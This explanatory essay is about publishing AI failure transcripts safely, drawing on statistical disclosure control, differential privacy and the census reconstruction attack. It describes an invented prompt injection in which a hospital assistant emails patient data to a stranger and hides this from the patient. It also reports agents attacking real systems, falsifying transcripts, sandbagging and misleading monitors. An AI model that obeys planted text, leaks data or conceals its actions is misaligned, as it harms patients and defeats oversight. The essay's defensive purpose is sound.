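# Publishing AI failure cases without releasing usable attack material or private data

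## What a failure case contains and why it is hard to publish

A failure case is a record of one episode in which an AI system did something harmful, unauthorised or unintended. AI laboratories, businesses that deploy AI systems and researchers who test them all hold such records. Anyone who builds or oversees a similar system could learn from them, yet few become public. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes real-world data on agent failures as scarce. (An agent is an AI model that can act through tools, such as an email account or a database.) The failures that do become public tend to be dramatic, like the coding agent that deleted a company's live database, while subtler ones that companies find themselves stay internal.

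Worry about reputation is one reason AI failures go unpublished, and no technique will remove that worry. But organizations and people willing to publish their records still have a problem, because a record may contain a patient's illness, a working attack or a company's secrets. National statistical offices have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They use a set of methods called disclosure control to publish detailed data about people to whom they have promised confidentiality. Whether those methods work for AI failures depends first on what the records contain.

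### The anatomy of a transcript

The core of a failure case is usually the transcript, the step-by-step log of the episode. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and what the tools return. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model writes before it answers or acts.

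Logging software records much more than the text exchanged with a model. For each call to a model, the format in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* has fields for the input messages, available tools, settings, output, any error and completion time. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to determine what a record of a security incident should contain, recommends adding every read from and write to the agent's memory, the origin of each outside document, and the identity under which each tool call ran. The resulting record can be very long. One transcript that Anthropic released in 2026, of a model that attacked real computers during a security exercise, contains 1,881 actions, too many to check for stray names in an afternoon.

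In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to schedule appointments. A patient writes to move hers and attaches a referral form that she downloaded from the web and filled in. A stranger has altered the form to include a hidden instruction. The assistant reads the form, follows the instruction and emails the stranger a file about other patients. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the system will read it, without ever addressing the system directly.

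| Line | Content | Private data | Attack material | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor's standing instructions: which tools the assistant has and when it may send email | no | no | yes |
| 2 | The patient's message: name, date of birth, request for a new date | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | The text of the form: her details and illness, with the planted instruction among them | yes | yes | yes |
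| 4 | The chain of thought, which repeats the instruction and treats it as a clinic rule about her referral | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | A tool call that searches the clinic's shared folder | no | no | yes |
| 6 | The tool result: a week's appointments for forty other patients | yes | no | no |
| 7 | A tool call that emails the list to the stranger, with a cover note worded as the form dictated | yes | yes | yes |
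| 8 | The reply to the patient, which confirms her new date and omits the email | yes | no | yes |

A publisher can delete the forty patients' details in line 6 without losing anything that explains the failure. The form, the chain of thought and the outgoing email (lines 3, 4 and 7) are harder to edit because each contains attack material, private data and evidence of why the assistant failed, and they are the lines an investigator most wants. Suppose the planted instruction refers to "the condition named above". When the assistant restates the instruction in line 4, it names the patient's illness in the middle of the attacker's wording. The same sentence shows that the assistant obeyed because it took the instruction for part of her referral, so the publisher cannot remove the private data without also removing some of the explanation.

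The case is realistic. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data through a flaw called EchoLeak. Agents also leak data without an attacker. In the tests of *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which included healthcare tasks, an agent sometimes sent sensitive content to a wider audience than the task required. One cause was what the paper calls accumulation, in which the agent gathers information step by step and causes harm when it later combines and sends it. A publisher may therefore find private data from line 6 again in line 7 or any later line.

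### Why outsiders want it

One use of the details in a failure case is to check a diagnosis. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) tried to explain EchoLeak from the public advisories but could not settle on a cause. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed the commands anyway. Each would need a different fix. To decide between them, the researchers would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

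Anthropic's work on its own incidents shows what the exact text makes possible. The company first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. It later withdrew that as too strong, after staff had re-run the models from chosen points in the transcripts with the text edited. In one such test, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model read, and in 40% when three turns of the model's own activity came in between. A reader with only the first written summary would have had the wrong explanation and no means of finding out. (Re-running also takes access to the same model, which a transcript does not supply.)

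Researchers also use transcripts to test monitors, programs that read an agent's log and flag misconduct. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains 10,919 agent transcripts for this purpose. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. Access to the chain of thought made little difference in catching agents that cheated on a task, but it was key to catching deliberate underperformance, which often leaves no trace in the output. In Anthropic's worst incident, access to the chain of thought made the monitor less effective. It flagged about 1% of actions with access and about 50% without, because the reasoning described the targets as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true. Nobody can reproduce either result if the publisher removes the reasoning. Real cases are scarce here too. METR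 found few natural examples of the behaviours that worry it most, and warns that the examples it produced by instructing agents to misbehave may be unrealistic.

Failure cases alone are not enough to compare systems. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events. Among the 336 in which a generative system itself acted, 24% did real harm. That figure mostly reflects how events reach the public. Across the full catalogue, 179 of 202 field attacks and spontaneous failures did harm, against 5 of 285 researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. EchoLeak is counted as harmless because nobody documented harm to a customer. Kumar and colleagues refuse to derive failure rates from the catalogue because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gets closer to a rate by searching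 8,600 transcripts of real use, some from a public dataset, for misbehaviour. A holder who wants outsiders to compare systems therefore has to release the transcripts without failures as well, and those contain just as much private data.

Accountability is another reason to publish the records. Ezell and colleagues point out that as long as the records stay with the developer, outsiders depend on its own analysis, and it has little incentive to share unflattering findings. Unlike researchers, regulators and courts ask for proof that a record is genuine, and every redaction makes that harder to check. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a hacking incident at OpenAI and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts.

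### Four reasons for withholding

The first difficulty is private data. Statisticians would call a collection of transcripts microdata, meaning data with one record per person or event rather than totals. Eurostat's *Microdata Access*, a guide from the European Union's statistical office, distinguishes two kinds of detail that can identify someone in such a record. Direct identifiers, such as a name, an address or a social security number, are enough on their own. Indirect identifiers can identify someone in combination, especially when the values are rare. If the hospital deletes the patient's name but the form still describes a retired ferry pilot of seventy-one with an unusual muscle disease, her neighbours will know who she is. Disclosure risk, the chance that a reader learns whom a record concerns or learns a private fact about that person, seldom falls to zero. In its 2023 guidance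 on de-identifying government datasets, NIST, the US standards institute, quotes the health department's view that properly de-identified medical data still carries a very small risk. It adds that a published file is difficult if not impossible to recall. Publishers can reduce the risk by removing or blurring details, or by limiting who reads them. The hospital cannot simply accept the risk on its own authority, since the data belongs to the patient and to forty people who never used the assistant.

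Attack material poses a separate risk from private data. The planted wording in line 3 identifies nobody, but a reader could copy it into another form and send it to another hospital. The risk to watch is residual hazard, the help that a sanitized case still gives someone trying to cause harm, beyond what is already public. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends sharing sanitized traces without exploit strings or sensitive tool settings, and releasing details in stages. Kumar and colleagues keep their registry to short excerpts and add no new exploit text. Once the vendor has fixed the assistant, the planted wording is much less useful to attackers, though other vendors may have the same flaw, but the patient's illness is still just as private.

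Disclosing trade secrets harms the company. Line 1 shows how the vendor instructs its product, and a rival might learn from a chain of thought how a laboratory trains its models. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but for intellectual-property reasons it allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning in the published report, and the investigators paraphrased others. The usual remedies are paraphrase, contracts and on-site reading. A company can also choose to disclose its own secrets, which makes this reason for withholding material different from privacy. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is protecting a real secret or hiding something embarrassing. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the more unusual concern that, where the law requires incident reports, someone might attack a system purely to force its owner to disclose confidential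 information.

The last reason is contamination, which happens when published transcripts end up in the text that developers use to train new models. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4 describes an instance. About 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment about a fictional company had entered the training data without the prompts that explained the fiction. An early version of the model then sometimes recited details of the fiction as fact, and Anthropic could no longer rely on tests drawn from that experiment. Anthropic now marks the transcripts it releases with canary strings, distinctive markers that let developers filter the text out. As a precaution, METR published only the 7,179 of its transcripts that covered tasks already public.

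Spoiled tests are a more solid concern than the more alarming possibility that models will learn to misbehave by reading about misbehaviour, for which the evidence is thin. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, using stories of misaligned AI for about 1% of the training text. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the stories and stayed at 40% on questions that did not. After the usual further training, the model with the extra stories did slightly better than the one without. A few hundred published failure cases would be a far smaller share of a training set.

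Fixing one of these problems mostly leaves the other three unsolved. The planted instruction still works if the hospital deletes every name, and forty patients are still exposed if it deletes only the instruction. A confidentiality contract may satisfy the vendor without giving the patients any say, and a canary string does not protect anyone from a human reader. Replacing the real transcript with a synthetic one can greatly improve privacy, but it does not necessarily prevent contamination, because the stories that Tice and colleagues used were also synthetic.

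Each remedy also reduces analytic utility, the extent to which conclusions drawn from the released version match those drawn from the original. NIST calls this accuracy and notes that the same file can be accurate for one purpose and useless for another. Changing the patient's age from seventy-one to "over sixty" does not affect any conclusion about the planted instruction. Removing the instruction does not affect a count of such attacks, but it prevents an engineer from seeing why this one worked.

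### The release tiers

Statistical offices can choose among several ways to release data. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) recommends that they consider public use files, licensed files and data enclaves, which differ in how heavily the office anonymises the data and who may use it. NIST also lists synthetic data and query systems that return protected answers. The same approach gives a set of release tiers for AI failures, each defined by what the holder releases, to whom and under what conditions.

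| Tier | What the holder releases | To whom | The hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Counts across many cases, perhaps with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on one person's influence on the output | Anyone | Adds one to the number of planted-instruction incidents |
| Written summary | A prose account without the log | Anyone | A paragraph on how hidden text in a form led to a leak |
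| Sanitized case | The real transcript with parts removed, replaced or paraphrased | Anyone | The eight lines, with altered patient details and a description of the instruction |
| Synthetic case | An artificial transcript that resembles real ones, with no one-to-one link to a real episode | Anyone | Another clinic, patient and form, with a similar failure |
| Licensed access | A copy of the data under a binding agreement | Vetted users | A copy for a university team, which may not pass it on |
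| Supervised access | Checked results only; the data stays in the holder's environment | Vetted users | Researchers read all eight lines on the holder's system and take away approved findings |
| Full public transcript | The complete log | Anyone | The eight lines as recorded |

Licensed and supervised access both admit only vetted people, but the data holder keeps much more control under supervised access. Eurostat sends researchers anonymised files under licence and requires them to destroy the files when the approved period ends. To use its more sensitive data, researchers must work in a dedicated room on its premises or connect through an accredited access point, and staff check their results before release.

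The same failure can also be published at several tiers at once. Ezell and colleagues propose putting a redacted log in the incident report and having the developer keep the complete log for investigators who request it. Pustozerova and colleagues also want the level of detail to depend on whether the reader is the public, someone trying to reproduce the failure, or a court.

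## What the mathematics of disclosure control can guarantee

A publisher could choose between these tiers more easily if it could prove that a particular release was safe. Such proofs exist for private data, within limits. Older methods make each person in a table look like several others. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, can apply to any kind of output. Neither works well for failure cases, which are long, mostly free text and often unique.

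### Hiding people in a group

A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees once gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and family members, with the names removed. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and matching it to those records. Six voters had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so the match identified his medical records. Sweeney estimated that 87% of the US population was probably unique by ZIP code, sex and date of birth.

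Sweeney's remedy starts with a list of quasi-identifiers, the facts in a record that an outsider might also find elsewhere. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of those facts in the table appears in at least k records. The holder can achieve this by making values less precise or dropping records. Suppose a group of hospitals has six failure cases, and case 1 involves the retired ferry pilot whose referral form contained a planted instruction.

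| Case | Age | District | Released as | Illness | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | Harbour | 70s, north | Muscle disease | Emailed a file to a stranger |
| 2 | 74 | Harbour | 70s, north | Diabetes | Booked the wrong clinic |
| 3 | 78 | Mill Lane | 70s, north | Asthma | Emailed a file to a stranger |
| 4 | 34 | Station | 30s, south | Depression | Emailed a file to a stranger |
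| 5 | 36 | Station | 30s, south | Depression | Deleted an appointment |
| 6 | 39 | Park | 30s, south | Depression | Booked the wrong clinic |

The hospitals publish only the last three columns. Each combination of age and district now occurs three times, so the table is 3-anonymous, and a neighbour who looks for the ferry pilot finds three candidates. A neighbour of the patient in case 5 cannot tell which of the last three rows is his, but she still learns that he has depression, because all three patients do.

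Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call this a homogeneity attack and show that it need not be rare. If 60,000 records are divided into groups of five, with three possible illnesses spread at random, about 148 groups will contain only one illness, revealing the diagnoses of about 740 people. They also describe attackers who use background knowledge. For example, a neighbour who has seen the ferry pilot struggle with the stairs can make a good guess at which of the three illnesses she has.

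The l-diversity condition requires the private values within each group to vary. In its simplest form, each group must contain at least l different values. The hospitals could satisfy it with l = 4 by merging all six patients into one group, "30s to 70s, any district". The table would then be nearly useless for studying age or place, and since half the patients have depression, the neighbour could still guess the diagnosis correctly half the time.

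A publisher of totals can set a minimum cell count and leave out any figure below it. With a minimum of three, the hospitals would report the three cases of a file emailed to a stranger but leave out the two wrong bookings and the one deleted appointment. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* proves that such a rule protects people against an attacker who only observes, provided that each person is unlikely to be in the count and the expected total is below the minimum.

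Even large totals can reveal information about one person when they are compared. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) gives the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both answers may be in the thousands, but the difference reveals X's status. The hospitals could make the same mistake by publishing a total of forty incidents and then, after one patient withdraws her data, a corrected total of thirty-nine.

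### Free text

Sweeney's method assumes that the data holder can tell which facts an outsider might know. This is manageable with three or four columns, though Sweeney concedes that a holder may misjudge it. In a transcript, a patient may mention her years on the ferry, a daughter's wedding that clashes with the appointment, and a consultant who kept her waiting in March, each of which somebody else knows. Dwork and Roth note that outsiders identified Netflix subscribers in supposedly anonymous records by matching them with a public film site, and that the titles of three films and the rough dates on which someone watched them can be enough to identify that person. Most long conversations contain more clues than that.

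It is therefore safest to assume that any part of the text could identify its writer. Under that assumption, a transcript is 2-anonymous only if the collection contains another with the same words. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Near-Linear Deterministic Time* (2025) puts the number of possible web addresses of up to twenty characters at 10^36 or more, and a patient's message may be several hundred characters long. Apart from stock phrases and copied passages, two people practically never write the same thing. Almost every transcript is a group of one, so a minimum cell count of two would suppress nearly the whole collection.

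The publisher could make the text less specific, as it does with ages. The patient's message would become "asks to move an appointment", and the chain of thought would become "treats text in the form as a clinic rule". If the descriptions were general enough, many cases would share the same one and the collection would be k-anonymous. But a table like the one above would have replaced the transcripts, and an engineer could use it to count failures but not to see how any of them happened.

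L-diversity also needs the private value in its own column, but in the hospital transcript the patient's illness is in the middle of the attacker's instruction. Lighter redaction may well lower the disclosure risk, though k-anonymity and l-diversity give no way to prove by how much.

### Differential privacy

k-anonymity is a property of a published table. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces the publication, and that procedure has to involve chance. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

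Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so whatever the hospitals publish was at most 11% more likely with the ferry pilot's data than without it. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction.

Since the condition covers every possible output, it holds regardless of what the reader already knows, including anything in a voter list. A reader may still learn something about a person. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then raise a smoker's premium, leaving him worse off. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so in their view it has not violated his privacy.

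To publish a count, the holder adds random noise to it, a method that *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) proposed for queries in general. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise has to hide a difference of 1. The standard choice is the Laplace distribution, in which a noise value x has density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). The curve peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε with each unit of distance from zero. Adding or removing a person shifts the curve by at most 1, so no answer becomes more than e^ε times as likely. The noise has scale 1/ε, which is also its average size.

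The privacy losses from separate releases add up, a rule known as composition. If the hospitals publish a table every month at ε = 0.1 and the same patient may be in all of them, a year of tables uses 1.2 of her privacy budget. Further calculation on the published numbers can't weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the original data. This post-processing property lets the hospitals round their figures or draw charts from them without using more of the budget, and it applies equally to any calculation an attacker makes.

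Everything so far depends on the unit of privacy, which is what counts as "one person's data". A holder could protect single messages, whole conversations or everything a user has ever written. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) uses the last of these and defines neighbouring datasets by removing one user's entire set of items. The choice makes a large difference. If the ferry pilot has had twenty conversations with the assistant and the hospitals protect each conversation at ε = 0.1, her conversations taken together are protected only at ε = 2.

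Even a guarantee for each user leaves some people out. The forty patients whose appointments the assistant looked up never used it. If their details are only in the ferry pilot's transcript, they share her protection, but only because removing her data removes theirs too. If the assistant fetched the same list for twenty users, removing one user's data leaves nineteen copies, and the bound for a patient on the list weakens from ε to 20ε. The protection is even weaker for someone whom many users write about. If 300 patients complain about the same doctor by name, a list of common complaints could include the doctor's name even though each of the 300 users had the full guarantee. To cover the doctor, the hospitals would have to define the unit as anyone mentioned and then find every mention, including nicknames and job titles, which is the same task that made k-anonymity fail.

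### What happens to a rare failure

Suppose the assistant changed three patients' medication doses without being asked, and the hospitals publish that count at ε = 0.1, which gives the noise a scale of 10. There is a 74% chance that the noise adds or subtracts more than three, and a 37% chance that the published figure is zero or negative. If the failure had never happened, there would still be a 37% chance of a published figure of three or more, so a reader could not tell the two cases apart. The count would still be useful for a failure that affected 500 people, because the same noise would shift it by more than 50 in fewer than 1% of releases.

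This calculation assumes that the hospitals fixed their list of failure types in advance and publish a figure for every type, including those with no cases. But the failures most worth publishing often fit no existing type. If the hospitals add a category because of one patient's case, the category's appearance reveals that her case is in the data, however much noise they add to its count. *Almost differential privacy*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, illustrates this with an open question about favourite colours, to which one person answers "ultramarine". Listing every possible answer in advance is impractical when there are 10^36 of them.

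The usual solution is to add noise to each count and then drop every category whose noisy count is below a threshold. Occasionally the noise will lift a category with one person in it over the threshold, so the definition needs a small allowance, δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If each person counts once, in one category, the threshold can be calculated from the noise distribution. Laplace noise exceeds a positive number t with probability ½ × e^(−εt). A category with one person is published only if the noise is at least the threshold minus 1. Setting the probability of that to δ gives a threshold of 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the threshold is about 14 people. With ε = 0.1 and the same δ, it is about 132.

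The guarantee limits how often any method can publish small groups. *Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues, 2020) derives the highest probability with which a category can be published under that guarantee. Its formulas give the following chances for ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001.

| People affected | Chance of release with Laplace noise and a threshold | Highest chance under any method |
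|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 7 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 14 | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 500 | practically certain | certain |

The best method barely improves on the simple one for small groups. The probability of publishing a category that contains one person is at most δ, whatever the value of ε. If δ is zero, the holder can publish no such category, however many people it contains. Later work has not removed this limit. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) extends the result to a newer variant of the definition, which gives better results when a holder combines many releases. It also proves that in some settings where people can belong to more than one category, no single method is best, and it finds that publishing the count along with the category worsens the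 trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

These upper limits apply to prose as well as counts. A program that writes synthetic transcripts under the same guarantee has at most roughly a δ probability of reproducing an unusual passage from one person's data, unless it would have produced the passage without that data.

### Privacy and hazard

Differential privacy hides the contribution of small groups "by design", according to a slide in the University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy*. In a survey of the whole population, this raises a question of fairness to minorities. It also conflicts with the main purpose of publishing failure cases, because a failure that has happened only once or twice may be the one that other hospitals most need to hear about.

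Suppose 500 patients have downloaded the altered referral form and sent it to their hospitals. The hospitals then publish a list of the instructions their assistants have found in uploaded documents, using ε = 1 and the threshold of 14. The planted instruction appears on the list word for word, ready to copy. The guarantee fully protects each of the 500 patients, since nobody can tell from the list whether she sent in the form. But a failure that has happened only once, such as an assistant altering a dose and hiding the change from the doctor, has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

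Differential privacy is designed to limit how much a release depends on any one person's data, so no choice of its privacy parameter ε limits residual hazard. The assistant's weakness to a certain wording is a fact about the assistant, just as the link between smoking and cancer is a fact about smoking, and it remains in the release whichever patient's record is removed. Even a procedure that ignores the database and prints the same working attack every time is differentially private with ε = 0, the strongest setting.

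Residual hazard counts only the help that publication gives attackers beyond what is already public. It is therefore fair to object that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, is hardly a secret if 500 users copied it from a forum. The objection is less convincing for the referral form, because the 500 patients passed on an instruction they had never seen, and the published list would show it to everyone.

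The threshold does stop some dangerous material. If a single attacker invents a new technique and tries it once, differential privacy will almost certainly keep it off the list, and new techniques have the most residual hazard. But this protection is accidental, because the number of people affected is a poor guide to how dangerous a text is. It is also easy to lose. Where the unit of privacy is an account, an attacker who uses twenty accounts counts as twenty people. The threshold also keeps the technique from the engineers who would have to defend against it.

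### Getting rare failures published

Collecting more data makes it possible to publish rarer failures, because the threshold rises very little as the collection grows. *Almost differential privacy* recommends a δ well below one divided by the number of people, so that the chance of exposing anybody stays small. For a million users, the post gives a threshold of only 15. If a failure affects one user in 100,000, a hospital group with 100,000 patients will see it about once and can't publish it. A developer with ten million users will see it about a hundred times, well above the threshold of about 19 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00000001.

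Hospitals that pool their records could get the same benefit, but they would need to put a hundred differently worded transcripts into one category. This doesn't weaken the guarantee if a program labels each patient's data by a fixed rule. A larger collection doesn't help with an incident that happens only once, such as a particular break-in by an agent.

The hospitals could also reserve some of the privacy budget for rare classes. If they list "altered a medication dose" as a category in advance and spend ε = 1 on it, the average noise falls from 10 to 1. A count of three would then be off by three or more in only 5% of releases. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing up money, because giving more to one part of a system leaves less for the others, and deciding which part should come first is a value judgement. Here, the patients who may have the most to hide,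 those whose doses were wrong, get the weaker protection.

Increasing the privacy budget, ε, helps much less when the category is not on a list. Under the formula of Desfontaines and colleagues, a category with three affected people would need an ε of about 6.6 to have an even chance of release at the same δ. An ε that large allows one person's data to make an output more than 700 times as likely. If only one person is affected, no ε gives the category an even chance of release at that δ.

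Constructed test cases avoid the problem because they contain no real person's data. Engineers can invent a patient, write a form with a planted instruction, give it to the assistant and record what happens. Differential privacy has nothing to protect in the transcript, so the case can be as unusual as they like. This holds only if the idea for the test did not come from a patient's record. If an engineer rewrites the ferry pilot's transcript with a new name and illness, the result still depends on the pilot's data. It may be quite safe in practice, but it no longer has the formal guarantee. Constructed cases may also be unrealistic, as METR warned about its own, and if the planted instruction works, the transcript contains a working attack.

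Screening for hazard therefore has to be a separate step, but the post-processing property of differential privacy makes it easy to add. A reviewer who sees only the list produced by the private procedure can delete any entry, or replace the planted instruction with "hidden text that poses as a clinic rule", without weakening the privacy guarantee. If she goes back to the original transcripts to decide what to cut, her decisions depend on patients' data and the guarantee no longer covers the result. She also needs a way to judge how much an entry would help an attacker, which the privacy budget does not measure.

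## What statistical agencies learned from releasing census and survey records

Statistical agencies have decades of experience with users who complain when the data is poor and researchers who try to break its privacy protection. The US census is the best-documented case. The Census Bureau has had to change its methods twice in recent years, first because its own staff broke the old protection and then because the government banned the new one.

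### Suppression, coarsening and swapping

The two oldest methods, coarsening (such as giving ages in ranges or rounding counts) and suppression (leaving figures out), work by publishing less. The Census Bureau (2026) says it publishes the full set of single-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its annual survey of households, only for places with at least 65,000 people, and a smaller set for places with at least 20,000. When the Bureau released a sample of individual records from the 2010 census, it identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents.

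Suppressing a figure, or leaving it out of a table, often fails to hide it because readers can work it out from the published totals. Suppose a hospital group reports twelve incidents at one clinic, nine of them wrong bookings, and leaves out the number of files emailed to strangers. If those are the only two categories, anyone can subtract and get three. The group would have to suppress the wrong bookings too, and then perhaps figures for other clinics. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, warn that an attacker who knows a single hidden figure may be able to work out an arbitrarily large share of the others. That figure may become public years after the table is published.

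Swapping leaves the tables complete. In the censuses from 1990 to 2010, the Bureau swapped some households, especially ones that stood out, with similar ones nearby before it made any tables. A reader who found an unusual household in a table could not be sure that it lived there. But the Bureau had to keep the details of the method secret, so users could not tell how much error swapping had introduced. An agency that uses differential privacy can publish its program and settings and needs to hide only the random numbers.

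### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The Census Bureau used to apply stricter rules to individual records than to tables, assuming that totals hide individuals. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for every resident. Most of the tables gave counts for each census block, the smallest area the Bureau maps, which can have only one resident. The team, mostly current and former Bureau staff, took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and treated every count as an equation. Software then searched for a list of people, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, that satisfied all the equations.

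One block in Alabama had sixteen residents. Some tables show the number of men and women in each age range, another shows how many residents were white and how many Black, and others repeat the age table for each race. Only one list of sixteen people is consistent with all of these tables.

To see how common this was, the team calculated how far any two valid lists for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list was possible. An attacker can do the same calculation with public tables to learn which reconstructed blocks are identical to the file after swapping, with most adults' ages in ranges. When the team compared the reconstruction with people's actual answers, about 92% of the records agreed with ages in ranges, and 47% with exact ages.

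The reconstructed records have no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to lists that include names. Using commercial data bought around 2010, the team assigned a race and ethnicity to 166 million named people and was right for 68 million of them (41%). To simulate a very well-informed attacker, the team also used names, ages and addresses from the census itself, and was right for 209 million of 268 million people (78%).

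Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, had already objected that nobody had compared the Bureau's earlier results with guessing. The Bureau had reported that 46% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national population, then drew new combinations of age and sex at random. These combinations matched someone on the block 53% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be correct for 78% of people, so guessing alone should match about 41% of the time. They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones, which is what chance would produce, whereas reconstruction should work best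 in small blocks.

They accepted that anyone could rearrange one set of tables into a near-perfect list of residents with ages in five-year groups, but argued that such a list poses no realistic threat. Ruggles later argued that an investigator would give up after realising that most of the reconstructed data was wrong. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, added that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each reconstruction would give people different identities.

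The calculation of how far two lists can differ answers much of Muralidhar's objection. Many blocks do have more than one solution, but at most 20% of the records nationwide can differ from the Bureau's file. The calculation also weakens Ruggles's argument, because an investigator can concentrate on the blocks with only one solution.

Abowd and colleagues replied that the simulation of chance matches let one resident match any number of random guesses, while their own method used each resident only once. But they conceded that, with the commercial data, guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block was right 46% of the time, more often than the reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that such a guess is not an attack, since the census is supposed to tell people what a neighbourhood is like. The Bureau's team agreed that,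 as in differential privacy, a breach occurs only if the person's own answers changed what could be inferred about them.

The team therefore looked at the about 3.4 million people who differed from their block's most common race or ethnicity, were the only person there of their sex and age range, and lived on a block with only one solution. With the commercial data, the attack assigned a race and ethnicity to 587,000 of them and was right 95% of the time. Guessing the block's most common answer was right 3% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's mix was right 21%.

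So the tables revealed little more about most residents than the neighbourhood did, as the critics said, but the Bureau was right about a minority. The attack correctly identified 560,000 people in this minority, less than 0.2% of the population. The share rises to about 0.7% if the attacker has the more accurate list. But people who differ from their neighbours most need protection, and an average over everybody hides what happens to them. A laboratory that tests its redactions by the average success of an attack could overlook such people too. Ruggles and Van Riper also argue that nobody would go to so much trouble to learn someone's age, sex and race, but this argument is weaker for transcripts, which may mention a person's illnesses.

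### How the 2020 system worked

For the 2020 census the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy, called the TopDown Algorithm. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) outlines how it works:

1. The Bureau chose a few figures to publish without noise, including the total population of each state and the number of homes in each block.
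2. It counted people by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and voting age, for the nation, the states, the counties and so on down to the blocks. It then added random noise to each count.
3. The noisy counts contradicted each other. Some were negative, and the blocks in a county no longer added up to the county. Starting with the nation and working down, a program looked for whole numbers that were never below zero, added up to the level above and stayed as close as possible to the noisy counts.
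4. The program turned these numbers into a file with one artificial record per person, from which the Bureau made the published tables.

The third step is post-processing, so it uses none of the privacy budget, but it can introduce bias. If a group has no members in most blocks, some of its noisy counts will be below zero. Raising those counts to zero adds people, so other counts have to be lowered to compensate.

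The Bureau measured its budget in a related unit, ρ, which makes it easier to add up the losses from many counts. It set the budget at 2.63 for the first tables, which states use to draw voting districts. Abowd and colleagues stress that no single value of ε is equivalent to this, but a standard conversion gives an ε of about 18 if δ is one in ten billion. At that ε, one person's answers could make an output 66 million times as likely, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as it could at an acceptable level of privacy, not to provide a very strong guarantee.

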